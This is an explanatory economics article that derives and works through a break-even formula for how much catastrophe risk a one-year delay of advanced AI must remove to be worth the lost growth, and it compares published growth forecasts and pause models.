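# How much catastrophe risk must a one-year delay of AI remove to be worth its cost?

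## How can a year of delay be weighed against a lower risk of catastrophe?

Economists who write about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) usually have in mind systems that can do research and invention in place of people. Such systems could make economies grow several times faster, but they could also cause a catastrophe, an event that ends humanity or destroys almost all the value of its future. Delaying them by a year postpones the growth or permanently loses some of it, but may also make catastrophe less likely by giving people another year to learn how to prevent it. The break-even risk reduction, r*, is the fall in the probability of catastrophe at which a one-year delay has the same expected value as no delay. The delay is worthwhile if it lowers the probability by more than r*.

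AI developers now debate this choice in public. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the head of the AI company Anthropic, writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years and greatly speed up economic growth. He also asks the industry to slow down, because he thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong" if developers spent it on safety work. Other major developers backed the call, according to White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. But "greatly" doesn't specify how much the risk would fall, and cured diseases and faster growth are measured in different units from a chance of extinction.

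Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, has done the most useful work on expressing the losses from delay and the reduction in catastrophe risk in the same units. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023) compares launching a risky AI with never launching it. Jones notes at the end that waiting until the risk is lower may be best, a possibility his models leave out. His way of valuing lives and wealth can be applied to a one-year delay with little change.

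### Expected value and percentage points

The expected value of a gamble is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. A 90% chance of a future worth 1,000 and a 10% chance of a future worth nothing has an expected value of 900. If we judge by expected value, this gamble is exactly as good as a guaranteed future worth 900.

Some people will not accept expected value as a way to weigh extinction. Jones points out that his calculation treats a 10% chance that everyone dies like the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person faces the same 10% chance of dying either way. Many people feel that the risk to everyone is worse. For those who agree, the break-even risk reduction calculated from expected value is somewhat too high, because preventing extinction is worth more to them than the calculation assumes.

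The break-even reduction in risk is measured in percentage points. Each percentage point removed saves, in expectation, a hundredth of the future's value, whatever the starting risk. A fall from 10% to 9% is therefore worth as much as a fall from 2% to 1%, although the first cuts the risk by a tenth and the second halves it. A forecast that another year of safety research would "cut the risk by a tenth" can't be compared with the break-even without an estimate of the starting risk. For that estimate, *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5% or 10%, depending on the wording of the question.

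### What a year of life is worth

Governments face a smaller version of this problem when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. They usually use the value of a statistical life, which is based on what people pay to avoid small risks of death. The US Environmental Protection Agency's guidance page *Mortality Risk Valuation* gives an example. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $100 to lower their own chance of dying in the next year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent an average of one death among them, so the value of a statistical life in that group is $10 million. The agency stresses that this figure does not estimate what anyone would pay to save a particular person from certain death.

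Small reductions in the risk of death aren't sold on their own, so researchers infer their price from other choices. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) relies on wage studies, which estimate how much more employers must pay for a more dangerous job after accounting for other differences between jobs. Other studies look at what people spend on safer cars or smoke detectors. These estimates are imprecise, because workers may misjudge the dangers of their jobs and the results depend heavily on the statistical methods used. The department averaged nine wage studies to reach $9.1 million in 2012 prices, and excluded two others, at about $22 million and $36 million, as implausibly high. Its figure has since risen with prices and incomes, and the Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis*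 (2021) now puts it at $14.2 million for 2025.

To value a year of life, Jones's 2023 paper divides $10 million, the value of a 40-year-old's life, by the 40 years that person has left. The result is $250,000 a year. Average American consumption is about $40,000 in that paper, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. With newer figures the ratio is 5.8, because $14.2 million spread over 40 years is $355,000 a year, and consumption per person was $61,285 in 2025 according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Personal consumption expenditures per capita*. Jones's 2025 paper implies a ratio of about 4.5, mostly because it compares the old round $10 million with more recent consumption. Six is a fair round number for the United States.

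A year of life is worth six times what a person spends in it because the first dollars buy food and shelter, which matter much more than the minor things bought with the last dollar. Valuing the year at the amount spent treats every dollar as if it were worth only as much as the last, which leaves out most of the year's value.

Valuations based on small risks are hard to extend to large ones. At $10 million a life, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which Jones notes is more than a year's American output per head, about $85,000. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, he concluded that even a 1% risk from AI justifies economically large measures. Yet the Department of Transportation's 2016 guidance warns that willingness to pay stops rising in proportion to risk once the payment would take up a substantial part of a person's income. Multiplying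 $14.2 million by a 10% risk would therefore give a figure that people could not pay and that no study of wages supports. Jones's models avoid this multiplication. They use the evidence on small risks only to set how wellbeing compares with consumption at today's standard of living, then weigh the large risk in units of wellbeing. The result still depends on choices about small risks, but it does not require anyone to pay more than they have.

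### What extra wealth adds

AI-driven growth would raise consumption far above today's level, so the calculation also needs a rule for how wellbeing rises with consumption. The simplest common rule is log utility, the assumption that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing, without limit. In Jones's version the wellbeing of one person in one year is

u(c) = 6 + ln c

where c is consumption as a multiple of today's American average, ln is the natural logarithm, and death counts as zero. At today's consumption the year is worth 6. Doubling consumption adds 0.69, so the year becomes about 12% better. Ten times today's consumption makes it worth 8.3, and to reach 10 takes consumption about 55 times today's. For scale, Jones puts the rise in American output per head since 1870 at about 18-fold. A catastrophe, by contrast, takes away the whole 6 and everything on top of it.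 This is the main reason why fairly small reductions in risk can make up for a large loss of wealth.

The evidence for log utility is decent, at least over the incomes people have now, but nobody has data on people 55 times as rich as the average American. *The increasing cost of happiness* recounts the finding that people's satisfaction with their lives keeps rising with the logarithm of household income, while their day-to-day mood stopped improving at about $75,000. Later studies confirmed that satisfaction tracks income more closely than mood does. HM Treasury, the British finance ministry, also assumes log utility in *Discounting* (2026), though the same document cites estimates in which extra consumption loses value somewhat faster. The risk-aversion coefficient (γ) measures how fast it loses value, and log utility has a γ of 1. In an independent review for the Treasury, *Green Book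 Discount Rate Review*, Freeman and Groom (2026) recommend a slightly higher γ of 1.25. When γ is above 1, wellbeing has a ceiling, which makes the lost growth worth less and so lowers the break-even.

The 6 in the formula is the value of a year of life for an average American. With log utility, that value falls to 3.7 for someone who consumes a tenth as much. Jones observes that poorer people would accept a greater risk of death in exchange for growth.

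### Discounting wellbeing

Much of what AI might bring or destroy lies decades ahead, and most official appraisals give later benefits less weight. HM Treasury discounts money at 3.5% a year. Two points of that are included because people will probably be richer later, so an extra pound will do them less good. The other 1.5 points are for time itself, with half a point for impatience and one point for unforeseen disasters. Only this second part belongs in this calculation. The Treasury uses it alone for effects on life and health, since a year of life does not lose its worth as incomes rise. A benefit 30 years away keeps 36% of its weight at 3.5% and 64% at 1.5%.

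Log utility already accounts for richer people gaining less from an extra pound, so discounting at 3.5% as well would count this twice. The discount rate (ρ) is therefore the yearly rate at which the weight given to future wellbeing, rather than money, falls. Freeman and Groom would abolish the Treasury's separate rate for health and instead let the money value of health grow by about 2% a year, which they say makes no material difference to the result. For decisions big enough to change the course of the economy, which surely include those that affect human survival, they recommend working out the effects on welfare directly rather than relying on a schedule of standard discount rates.

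### The break-even formula

Four quantities are enough to describe the choice, all of them in discounted wellbeing:

- p is the probability of catastrophe if the launch goes ahead on schedule.
- V is the value of the future if the launch goes ahead on schedule and no catastrophe happens.
- w is the value of the waiting year, the year of ordinary life that people have before the delayed AI is launched.
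- D is the value of everything after the waiting year, if no catastrophe happens.

A catastrophe has a value of zero, and it strikes at the launch or not at all. An on-schedule launch is then worth

(1 − p)V

If the delay lowers the probability of catastrophe by r, the delayed launch fails with probability p − r and succeeds with probability 1 − p + r. Delaying is worth

w + (1 − p + r)D

The waiting year is outside the bracket because people live through it before the launch, whatever the launch brings. D is smaller than V because the good years start later and may also be worse. Background risk, the yearly chance of human extinction from causes other than the AI launch, lowers D slightly further because humanity must survive one more year to reach the launch.

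At the break-even the two options are equal:

(1 − p)V = w + (1 − p + r*)D

Taking (1 − p)D and w over to the left leaves r* on its own side:

r*D = (1 − p)(V − D) − w

Now let "loss" stand for what the delay costs in a future without catastrophe. That is V − w − D, the value of the on-schedule future less the value of the waiting year and all that follows it. So V − D equals loss + w. Putting this in and collecting the terms in w gives

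r*D = (1 − p)·loss − p·w

and therefore

**r* = [(1 − p)·loss − p·w] / D**

The launch would have gone well with probability 1 − p, in which case people bear the loss from the delay. If it would instead have ended in catastrophe, which has probability p, the delay gives them one more year of life, worth w. The expected loss minus the expected gain is the net loss from waiting. Dividing it by D, which is what humanity keeps when a catastrophe does not happen, converts it into a probability.

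### A small case

Suppose, with invented numbers, that every year from a successful launch onward is worth 10, the figure for consumption 55 times today's, and that a year without AI is worth 6. Suppose also that each year counts for 1% less than the year before. Then the on-schedule future is worth V = 1,000, the year of waiting is worth w = 6, and the same future starting a year later is worth D = 990. The delay loses 1,000 − 6 − 990 = 4, the difference between a year worth 10 and a year worth 6.

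If p is 10%, launching on schedule is worth 900. A one-year delay that doesn't lower the risk is worth 6 + 891 = 897, which is 3 less. Each percentage point of risk removed adds 9.9, so to break even the delay has to remove 3 / 9.9, or about 0.30 percentage points, which would lower the risk from 10% to about 9.7%. The formula gives the same result: (0.9 × 4 − 0.1 × 6) / 990 = 0.0030.

| Risk on schedule (p) | Break-even r*, percentage points | r* as a share of p |
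|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 0.40 | all of it |
| 1% | 0.39 | 39% |
| 10% | 0.30 | 3% |
| 20% | 0.20 | 1% |
| 40% | 0 | none |
| 50% | −0.10 | none |

Over the first few rows, the break-even reduction changes slowly in percentage points but falls steeply as a share of the risk. The extra year must remove well over a third of the risk if someone puts it at 1%, but only a thirtieth if they put it at 10%. If the risk is below 0.4%, which is the loss divided by V, a delay would not be worth it even if it removed the whole risk. Two people can therefore agree about the economics and about how good safety researchers are at their jobs, and still disagree about the delay because they start from different estimates of the risk.

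The value of a life-year matters less. If a year today were worth 4.5, as Jones's later figures imply, and AI still made people 55 times richer, the break-even reduction at a 10% risk would be 0.37 percentage points instead of 0.30.

### When the break-even is negative

At a risk of 50%, the formula gives (0.5 × 4 − 0.5 × 6) / 990, which is −0.10 percentage points. Launching on schedule is worth 500, and launching a year later at the same risk is worth 6 + 495 = 501. The delay is therefore worthwhile even if it doesn't lower the risk, and would still be worthwhile if it raised the risk by up to 0.10 percentage points.

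This is no trick of the algebra. A person who must play Russian roulette for a large prize, and can choose the day, has a reason to put it off: a later date means more life beforehand. Against this stands the later arrival of the prize. When the gamble is dangerous enough, the extra year of life is worth more than the growth it postpones. The turning point comes where the two terms of the formula are equal, at

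p = loss / (loss + w)

which is 4 / 10, or 40%, in the small case.

A risk above the turning point favors much more than one year of delay, because if nothing changes, the same calculation will favor waiting again each year. In the small case, a world that never launched would get 6 a year forever, worth 600 in all, while launching at a 50% risk is worth 500. Waiting is better there as long as the risk stays above 40%. Jones finds a similar threshold for the choice between launching and never launching. With utility very close to log, and growth of 10% a year with AI and 2% without it, never launching is better once the risk passes 35%. If the AI also halved the yearly death rate, the threshold would be 57%, so counting higher incomes but not longer lives would understate the loss from waiting.

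Most of the researchers in the survey that Jones cites put the risk well below 40%. At their estimates, the waiting-year term lowers the break-even only slightly. In the small case, it lowers it by 0.06 percentage points at a risk of 10%.

### Catastrophes that leave something behind

Some disasters would be dreadful without reducing the future to nothing. Suppose that a share k of the future's value survives the catastrophe. An on-schedule launch is then worth (1 − p)V + pkV, the delayed launch changes in the same way, and the same steps as before lead to

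r* = [(1 − q)·loss − q·w] / [(1 − k)D], where q = p(1 − k)

If half the future's value survives the disaster, the break-even in the small case at a 10% risk rises from 0.30 to 0.71 percentage points. If nine-tenths survives, it rises to 3.9 points. Most of the rise comes from the denominator. When half the value would survive anyway, preventing the disaster saves only half as much, so the delay has to remove about twice as much risk. The numerator also grows a little, because the disaster no longer wipes out all the growth that an earlier launch would have brought, and postponing it brings less benefit. An outcome worse than extinction, such as lasting misery on a large scale, makes k negative and lowers the break-even.

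A person who says that AI carries a "10% risk of catastrophe" needs to say what kind of catastrophe they mean. If that 10% consists mostly of wars or collapses from which humanity would recover, a one-year delay would have to remove more risk than the break-even for extinction to be worth its cost.

### Three assumptions about the lost growth

The economy's response to a delay changes D, but not the waiting year or the on-schedule future. D depends on what happens to the growth that people miss.

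- Under a time shift, a delay moves AI-driven growth one year later and the economy then catches up with the path it would have followed.
- Under a permanent level loss, consumption stays a fixed percentage lower at every later date because of the delay.
- Under a permanent growth-rate loss, the yearly growth rate stays lower for ever because of the delay.

The break-even is very sensitive to the difference. Lowering D in the small case by 1%, from 990 to 980, raises the loss from 4 to 14. At a 10% risk, this quadruples the break-even from 0.30 to 1.2 percentage points.

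## How much growth would a year of delay cost?

The cost of a delay depends on how fast AI would make the economy grow, and forecasts differ by a factor of several hundred. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu expected AI to add at most 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. In a model from the research group Epoch AI, the world economy grows 30% a year by 2035. The cost also depends on how much of this growth a delay would stop. Capable AI is already on sale and most firms have barely begun to use it, so some of the growth could continue during a delay.

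### Growth with and without the delayed AI

The economy would keep growing during a delay, so a year's delay loses only the growth that AI would have added. If output would grow 10% a year with a new generation of AI and 2% without it, the loss is 8 percentage points. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a working paper from Anthropic's research institute, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) measure every effect of AI in this way, against an imagined American economy without AI. That economy grows 2.0% in the year to January 2030. In their "modest", "substantial" and "extreme" scenarios, growth is 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4%, so AI adds 0.4, 3.4 or 13.4 points.

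These scenarios diverge almost entirely after 2027. If AI takes years to raise growth, a delay costs little at first and more later, when the boom would have been under way.

Growth rates also make big differences in the size of an economy look small. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) advise people to ask first how much richer they expect the world to be in 15 years. Growth of 4.7% a year doubles an economy in that time. Growth of 16.6% a year makes it ten times as large, and a hundred times as large after 30 years.

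### What forecasters expect

The entries below from Acemoglu, the Penn Wharton Budget Model, the International Monetary Fund (IMF), the OECD, Goldman Sachs, Korinek and Suh, and Epoch AI come from Cunningham (2025), *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, which compiles many of the forecasts published up to late 2025. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) add a survey in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. A plus sign marks percentage points that AI adds to yearly productivity growth, and the other figures are total growth.

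| Forecast or scenario | Method | Horizon | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu, April 2024 | Share of tasks automated times cost saved | 10 years | +0.07 points |
| Penn Wharton, September 2025 | Exposure of jobs, cost savings and adoption | To 2035 | +0.15 points |
| IMF, April 2025 | Acemoglu's method applied to Europe | 5 years | +0.2 points |
| OECD, June 2025 | Gains per task in a model of linked industries | 10 years | +0.4 to 1.3 points in the most exposed countries |
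| Goldman Sachs, March 2023 | Tasks that AI could do in over 900 occupations | 10 years from wide adoption | +1.5 points |
| Economists in Karger and colleagues | Survey, assuming rapid AI progress | 2045–49 | 3.5% |
| AI experts in Karger and colleagues | Survey, assuming rapid AI progress | 2045–49 | 5.3% |
| Korinek and colleagues, September 2026 | Task model with three scenarios | 2030 | 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% |
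| Korinek and Suh, March 2024 | Simulation of full automation | Within 20 years | 18% |
| Epoch AI, March 2025 | Simulation of computing power, automation and investment | By 2035 | 30% |

The lowest figures come from multiplying a few numbers. Acemoglu took 20% of American tasks to be exposed to AI and assumed that firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. AI saves 27% of the labor cost of each one. Labor is only part of total cost, so productivity rises by no more than 0.71% over the decade. Small changes to the inputs change the result a great deal. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares Acemoglu's paper with one by Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, who used the same formula. Their median estimate was 0.68 percentage points a year, nearly ten times his annual figure.

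Both papers used estimates of which tasks GPT-4-era models could do. Those models are long out of date, so the papers are of little use for predicting what future AI could add. They mostly estimate the gain from software that firms can already buy, and delaying the next generation of models would leave most of that gain in place.

The survey by Karger and colleagues ran from October 2025 to February 2026. It covered 69 economists, 52 AI experts who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, and members of the public. Every group's median forecast for growth up to 2030 was close to 2.5% a year, against about 2.0% in the usual official and private projections. The researchers then asked everyone to suppose that by 2030 AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. Economists gave this a 14% chance, and their median forecast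 for annual growth in the late 2040s in that case was only 3.5%. The AI experts' median forecast was 5.3%. Their typical 90th percentile was 9.3%, although some expected growth well above 10%.

Cunningham argued that people disagree about growth mainly because they disagree about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues found that people disagree more about what very capable AI would do to the economy. Moll and Imas, for example, think an explosion in capabilities is already happening, but they call growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" in the next 10 to 15 years and regard 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline.

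Bottlenecks are the main reason for such caution. Suppose a product takes ten hours of work and AI does five of them instantly. Output per worker doubles but can rise no further, because people still have to do the other five hours. To raise output tenfold, AI must take over nine of the ten. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, calls the remaining human tasks weak links and expects large gains only after AI has automated the vast majority of them. According to Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, the model that Jones and Tonetti built on this idea yields output about 4% higher by 2040 and a growth explosion that might become detectable only after 2100. Their fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040. The blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (Bayesian Investor, 2026) predicts at least 30% by then, because its author thinks automation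 will come sooner than Jones allows.

Growth of 10% or more is possible in theory. If machines can do nearly all work, including building more machines, a shortage of workers no longer limits production. Moll and Imas get explosive growth from an ordinary textbook model with this assumption, but they doubt that all the necessary conditions will hold at once. Automation would have to spread quickly through the whole economy, and people would have to keep spending heavily on automated goods instead of shifting to whatever remains scarce. Firms would need buyers and would have to invest, AI-driven cyberattacks would have to stay limited, and AI would have to speed up research enormously. Moll and Imas have bet money that American growth per person will stay below 15% in every year through 2033.

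People inside the industry expect faster growth. Moll and Imas quote Amodei on growth of 10–15% a year and the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner on 30% or more. The simulations give these numbers less support than they seem to. Ege Erdil, the lead author of Epoch AI's model, does not himself expect US growth to average 30% over the next ten years. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* reports that some outside reviewers saw the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, while others thought the model may understate how much AI could speed up technological progress.

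Economic data cannot settle the matter yet, because all three of Korinek's scenarios predict small effects today. American output per hour outside farming rose 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) judge that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably has older causes.

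### Halting new models or halting their use

A halt to new frontier models, the most capable ones, would stop developers from releasing anything stronger, but firms could keep adopting the models already on sale. A halt to deployment would stop that adoption too, so it would cost more. Amodei's proposal concerns the development of new models.

Use of already released models could still grow a lot, since Carollo and colleagues find that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all. Korinek's model separates the share of tasks that AI can affect from the share of those tasks for which people use it. In the extreme scenario these shares are 50% and 60%, so people use AI for 30% of all tasks by 2030. In the modest scenario both are 20%, so they use it for 4%. Combining the modest scenario's capabilities with the extreme scenario's adoption roughly approximates a long halt to new models. People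 would then use AI for 12% of tasks, the same share as in the substantial scenario, though weaker models would save less on each task.

Over longer periods, growth depends much more on new capabilities. Jones and Tonetti calculated that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks, American private business would have lost about 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (the growth that extra labor and capital do not explain) up to 2023. But their hypothetical freeze lasts 73 years and prevents firms from giving new tasks to existing machines, which firms could still do during a halt to new AI models. The 87% is therefore far too high for a one-year halt.

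If the low forecasts are right, halting new models would cost little, because most of the growth in those forecasts comes from wider use of existing AI. The high forecasts depend on systems that do not exist yet, so a halt would delay most of the growth in them.

A halt could also hurt the economy before any new model was due. In the third quarter of 2026 American GDP grew at a 3.4% annual rate, as Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, and business investment grew at its fastest pace since 2020. Companies that expected no new models for a year might suddenly order fewer chips and data centers, which could cause a recession. Some of the loss would fall abroad, because the United States imports many of the chips, and some would be temporary, because the home building that data centers have been crowding out could recover.

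### The worked example

The worked example leaves out this short-run disruption and follows the consumption of an average person under simple assumptions:

- If AI arrives on schedule, consumption grows 10% a year for 30 years and 2% a year for ever after.
- Without new AI, consumption grows 2% a year.
- Utility is logarithmic, and a year at today's standard of living is worth 6.
- The discount rate, ρ, is 2% a year unless another rate is given.

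The 10% growth rate is an illustration from Jones, who deliberately picked a high value to give AI the benefit of the doubt. It is about twice what Moll and Imas consider reasonable and nearly twice the AI experts' median under rapid progress. But it is at the bottom of Amodei's range and well below Korinek's extreme scenario and Epoch AI's 30%. Assuming that 10% growth lasts for 30 years is stronger still, since it makes people 20 times as rich as today, compared with 1.8 times without AI.

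There is still good reason to use a high figure because, as Jones notes, AI seems most likely to threaten human survival in the same scenarios where it could transform living standards. Someone who takes the risk of extinction seriously has usually already assumed very powerful AI, so pairing that risk with growth of 2.5% would understate the cost of delay.

In other respects the example probably overstates what people would lose. The forecasts are mostly about GDP, and a booming economy may have to invest much of its extra output at first, which leaves less to consume. In Korinek's extreme scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56% larger than it would be without AI. The whole increase in GDP in that scenario also goes to the owners of capital. Extra dollars do the rich less good, so if they get most of the gain, the average gain in consumption overstates the gain in wellbeing. However,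 the example also ignores longer lives and any benefits that GDP misses, and including them would make the loss larger.

With growth and discounting spread evenly through each year, the value of the on-schedule future without catastrophe is

**V = 6/ρ + 0.02/ρ² + 0.08(1 − e^(−30ρ))/ρ²**

The first term is the value of living at today's standard for ever. Ordinary growth raises yearly wellbeing by 0.02 every year, and each increase is permanent. A permanent increase of 0.02 is worth 0.02/ρ when it begins. Because a new one begins every year, adding them all up means dividing by ρ again, which gives the second term. The third works in the same way for the extra 8 points of growth, which last only 30 years. Original calculations from these assumptions give the following values at a 2% discount rate:

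| Part of the future's value | Value |
|---|---|
| Living at today's standard | 300 |
| Ordinary growth of 2% a year | 50 |
| Extra growth from AI | 90 |
| **Total, V** | **440** |

AI growth makes up only a fifth of the total, even though it makes people 11 times richer than they would otherwise be. A future without the new AI would be worth 350, so launching on schedule is better than never launching if the risk of catastrophe is below about 20%. Jones's threshold for the same choice is higher, at 35%, because the 10% growth in his model never ends.

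The waiting year, w, is worth about 5.95. Discounting takes it slightly below 6, and ordinary growth adds back about 0.01. The same year with AI would be worth 5.99, so people lose very little while they wait. By the end of the year, though, consumption is 2% above today's level, whereas with AI it would have been 10.5% above. This leaves people 7.7% poorer than they would have been, and the cost of the delay depends mostly on how long that gap lasts.

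## What is the break-even if the lost growth is later regained?

Under a time shift, people are 7.7% poorer for about 30 years than they would have been without the delay, and then the economy catches up completely. In the worked example, the 30 years of 10% growth run from the end of year 1 to the end of year 31, instead of from today to the end of year 30. The gap closes during year 31, when the delayed economy is still growing by 10% a year and the on-schedule economy has slowed to 2%.

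The table gives consumption as a multiple of today's average. The last column is the total lost wellbeing, discounted at 2% a year, in units where a year at today's standard of living is worth 6. All figures in this section are original calculations unless a source is named.

| End of year | AI on schedule | AI one year late | Shortfall | Wellbeing lost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.11 | 1.02 | 7.7% | 0.04 |
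| 10 | 2.72 | 2.51 | 7.7% | 0.69 |
| 30 | 20.1 | 18.5 | 7.7% | 1.77 |
| 31 | 20.5 | 20.5 | none | 1.79 |
| 100 | 81.5 | 81.5 | none | 1.79 |

When the economy returns to its old path, people still don't recover the consumption they missed along the way. For an average American, the shortfall is about $5,200 a year at the end of year 1 and about $95,000 a year by year 30, which is more than that person consumes today. With log utility, the two losses are equally bad because each is 7.7% of what the person would otherwise have consumed. Someone missing $95,000 in year 30 is still 18.5 times as rich as the average American now.

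### The size of the loss

Log utility also makes the loss easy to calculate, because the delay affects only the part of V that comes from AI's extra growth, about 90.2 at a 2% discount rate. A one-year delay leaves the same gains in place but moves every one of them a year further away, which multiplies their value by e^(−ρ). The loss is the difference:

**loss = (1 − e^(−ρ)) · 0.08(1 − e^(−30ρ))/ρ²**

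When ρ is 2%, 1 − e^(−ρ) is 0.0198, so the loss is 0.0198 × 90.2 = 1.79. This is as bad as losing about three and a half months of life at today's standard of living.

The loss would stay finite even without discounting. The gap in yearly wellbeing grows from zero to 0.08 during year 1, stays there for 29 years and shrinks back to zero during year 31, which adds up to 0.08 × 30 = 2.4. AI eventually makes people 11 times richer than they would otherwise be, which adds 2.4 to wellbeing each year, and the delay takes away one such year, so the loss is again 2.4. After year 31 the two paths are identical, so the loss is the same whether humanity lasts another century or another million years. The loss from a catastrophe, however, is larger the longer humanity would have lasted.

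### The break-even at a 10% risk

The other quantities in the formula are w, the value of the waiting year, which is 5.95, and D, the value of everything after it, which is 440.2 − 5.95 − 1.79, or 432.5. With a 10% risk of catastrophe:

r* = (0.9 × 1.79 − 0.1 × 5.95) / 432.5 = 0.0023

The break-even is therefore about 0.23 percentage points. The delay is worthwhile if a year of safety work lowers the risk from 10% to below 9.77%, a cut of about one part in 43.

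At a 1% risk the break-even is 0.40 percentage points, which is two-fifths of the whole risk. It falls to 0.32 points at a 5% risk and 0.06 at 20%, and it reaches zero at 23%. Between about 20% and 23%, launching now is slightly better than launching next year at the same risk, but never launching is better than either. Launching later is worse because ordinary growth makes life without AI a little better every year, so people have more to lose, while the boom they would gain stays the same size.

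The result depends heavily on how much growth AI would bring. The next table keeps the 10% risk and the 30-year boom, and changes only the growth rate. Most of the rates come from forecasts for a particular year or period, so applying them to all 30 years is only a way to compare them.

| Yearly growth with AI | Where the rate comes from | Loss | Break-even r*, percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
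| 4.5% | Middle of Moll and Imas's baseline | 0.56 | −0.02 |
| 5.3% | AI experts' median under rapid progress | 0.74 | 0.02 |
| 10% | The worked example | 1.79 | 0.23 |
| 15.4% | Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario | 2.99 | 0.43 |
| 30% | Epoch AI's simulation | 6.25 | 0.77 |

In the first two rows the delay needs to remove almost no risk, because launching at a 10% risk is worse than never launching. The last row is hard to take literally, since 30 years of 30% growth would make people about 8,000 times as rich as today. If AI produced 30% growth only until it had delivered the same 11-fold gain as in the worked example, the boom would last less than nine years. The loss would then be 2.18 and the break-even 0.30 points. So under a time shift, how rich AI eventually makes people matters much more than how quickly it does so.

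### A six-month pause in a related model

In the worked example, all the danger comes at launch. Jones also has a simpler model in which the danger lasts as long as people use the AI, and they choose when to switch it off for good. With log utility, 10% growth and a 1% chance of extinction per year of use, the best choice is to run the AI for 40 years and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, so that extra consumption loses value faster, the best choice is to run it for four and a half years, with a 4% chance of extinction.

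Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*, a post for non-economists, extends this model. Houlden assumes 2% growth once the AI is switched off, where Jones assumed none. In a nearly logarithmic case, this cuts the best running time from 37 years to 15. Houlden also adds a six-month pause before the AI is first switched on. The AI brings 30% growth and a 1% yearly risk, and the pause lowers that risk by 5% or 10%, to 0.95% or 0.9%.

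In the most favorable case, the pause raised the discounted value of the future by 3.27%. It helped only when utility was close to logarithmic and either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger cut in risk. In every other case it lowered that value, and Houlden mentions losses of around 0.4%. Houlden attributes the losses to discounting, because the pause delays the benefits of growth.

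Losses at high γ are surprising, because a high γ means that AI adds little to wellbeing and six months without it should cost very little. A recalculation at a 2% discount rate finds that the pause helps in each of these cases:

| Risk-aversion coefficient (γ) | Yearly risk cut to 0.95% | Yearly risk cut to 0.9% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | +1.8% | +4.2% |
| 2 | +0.07% | +0.2% |

These figures include the six months of ordinary life before the launch, worth about 3. Leaving those months out would turn both gains at γ = 2 into losses of 0.7–0.8%. Houlden's calculation may have left them out, although something else could explain the disagreement. With log utility, the pause breaks even in the recalculation if it lowers the yearly risk from 1% to about 0.991%.

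But the pause does not lower the total chance of extinction. Houlden notes that people always choose to run the AI for longer after a pause, because each year of use is safer. In the log case with the larger cut in risk, they run it for 80 years instead of 70, and the total chance of extinction rises from 50% to 51%. The benefit of the safety work comes as extra growth. The model is therefore a poor guide to how far a delay must lower the total risk, but it shows that a small improvement in safety can justify a short pause.

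Houlden also looked for the best length of pause, assuming that each year of waiting cuts the yearly risk by 10% or 20%. In the original results, pausing was worthwhile only if the risk fell quickly and either γ or the discount rate was low. The best pause was five years in one such case, which brought the yearly risk down to 0.6%, and 13 years in another, which brought it down to 0.27%. In August 2025 Houlden added a correction explaining that the code had picked the best of the nearby options instead of the best overall, and that pausing is worthwhile in more cases than the original results showed. The post still shows the old table, which understates the case for pausing. The correction does not cover the six-month results.

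### When a delay is only a time shift

A delay is a pure time shift only if AI does as much for the economy when it comes late as it would have done on time. The halt has to end after a year, and developers have to be able to resume where they stopped, with their staff and equipment still in place. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) gives some reason to think they could. It models an AI lab that starts late and reaches every milestone later by the same amount, using a smaller share of its computing power because the total has grown in the meantime.

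The worked example's break-even of 0.23 percentage points also assumes that ordinary growth continues during the delay. Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024) considers a shift of all progress by a year, not just the part that comes from AI. If delaying AI held back everything else too, people would still be 2% poorer after the boom than they would have been without the delay, and the break-even would rise to 0.44 points. A halt to new AI models is unlikely to do this, since most of today's growth does not depend on them. Growth might even stay above 2% during the delay, because firms could keep adopting existing models. If that raised growth to 4%, the break-even would fall to 0.14 points.

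The economy might also catch up before year 31. The worked example assumes that delayed AI raises growth to the same 10% as AI on schedule, so the gap stays open until the boom ends. But a year of waiting could leave a backlog of chips, research ideas and business plans that makes growth faster once the new models arrive. If growth ran at 12% until the economy caught up, the gap would close by year 5 and the loss would shrink from 1.79 to 0.19. At a 10% risk, the break-even would then be −0.10 points, so the delay would be worthwhile even if the year of safety research did not reduce the risk. Growth of 12% is probably too optimistic if the bottlenecks that economists worry about are already holding growth at 10%, since a backlog of chips would not remove them.

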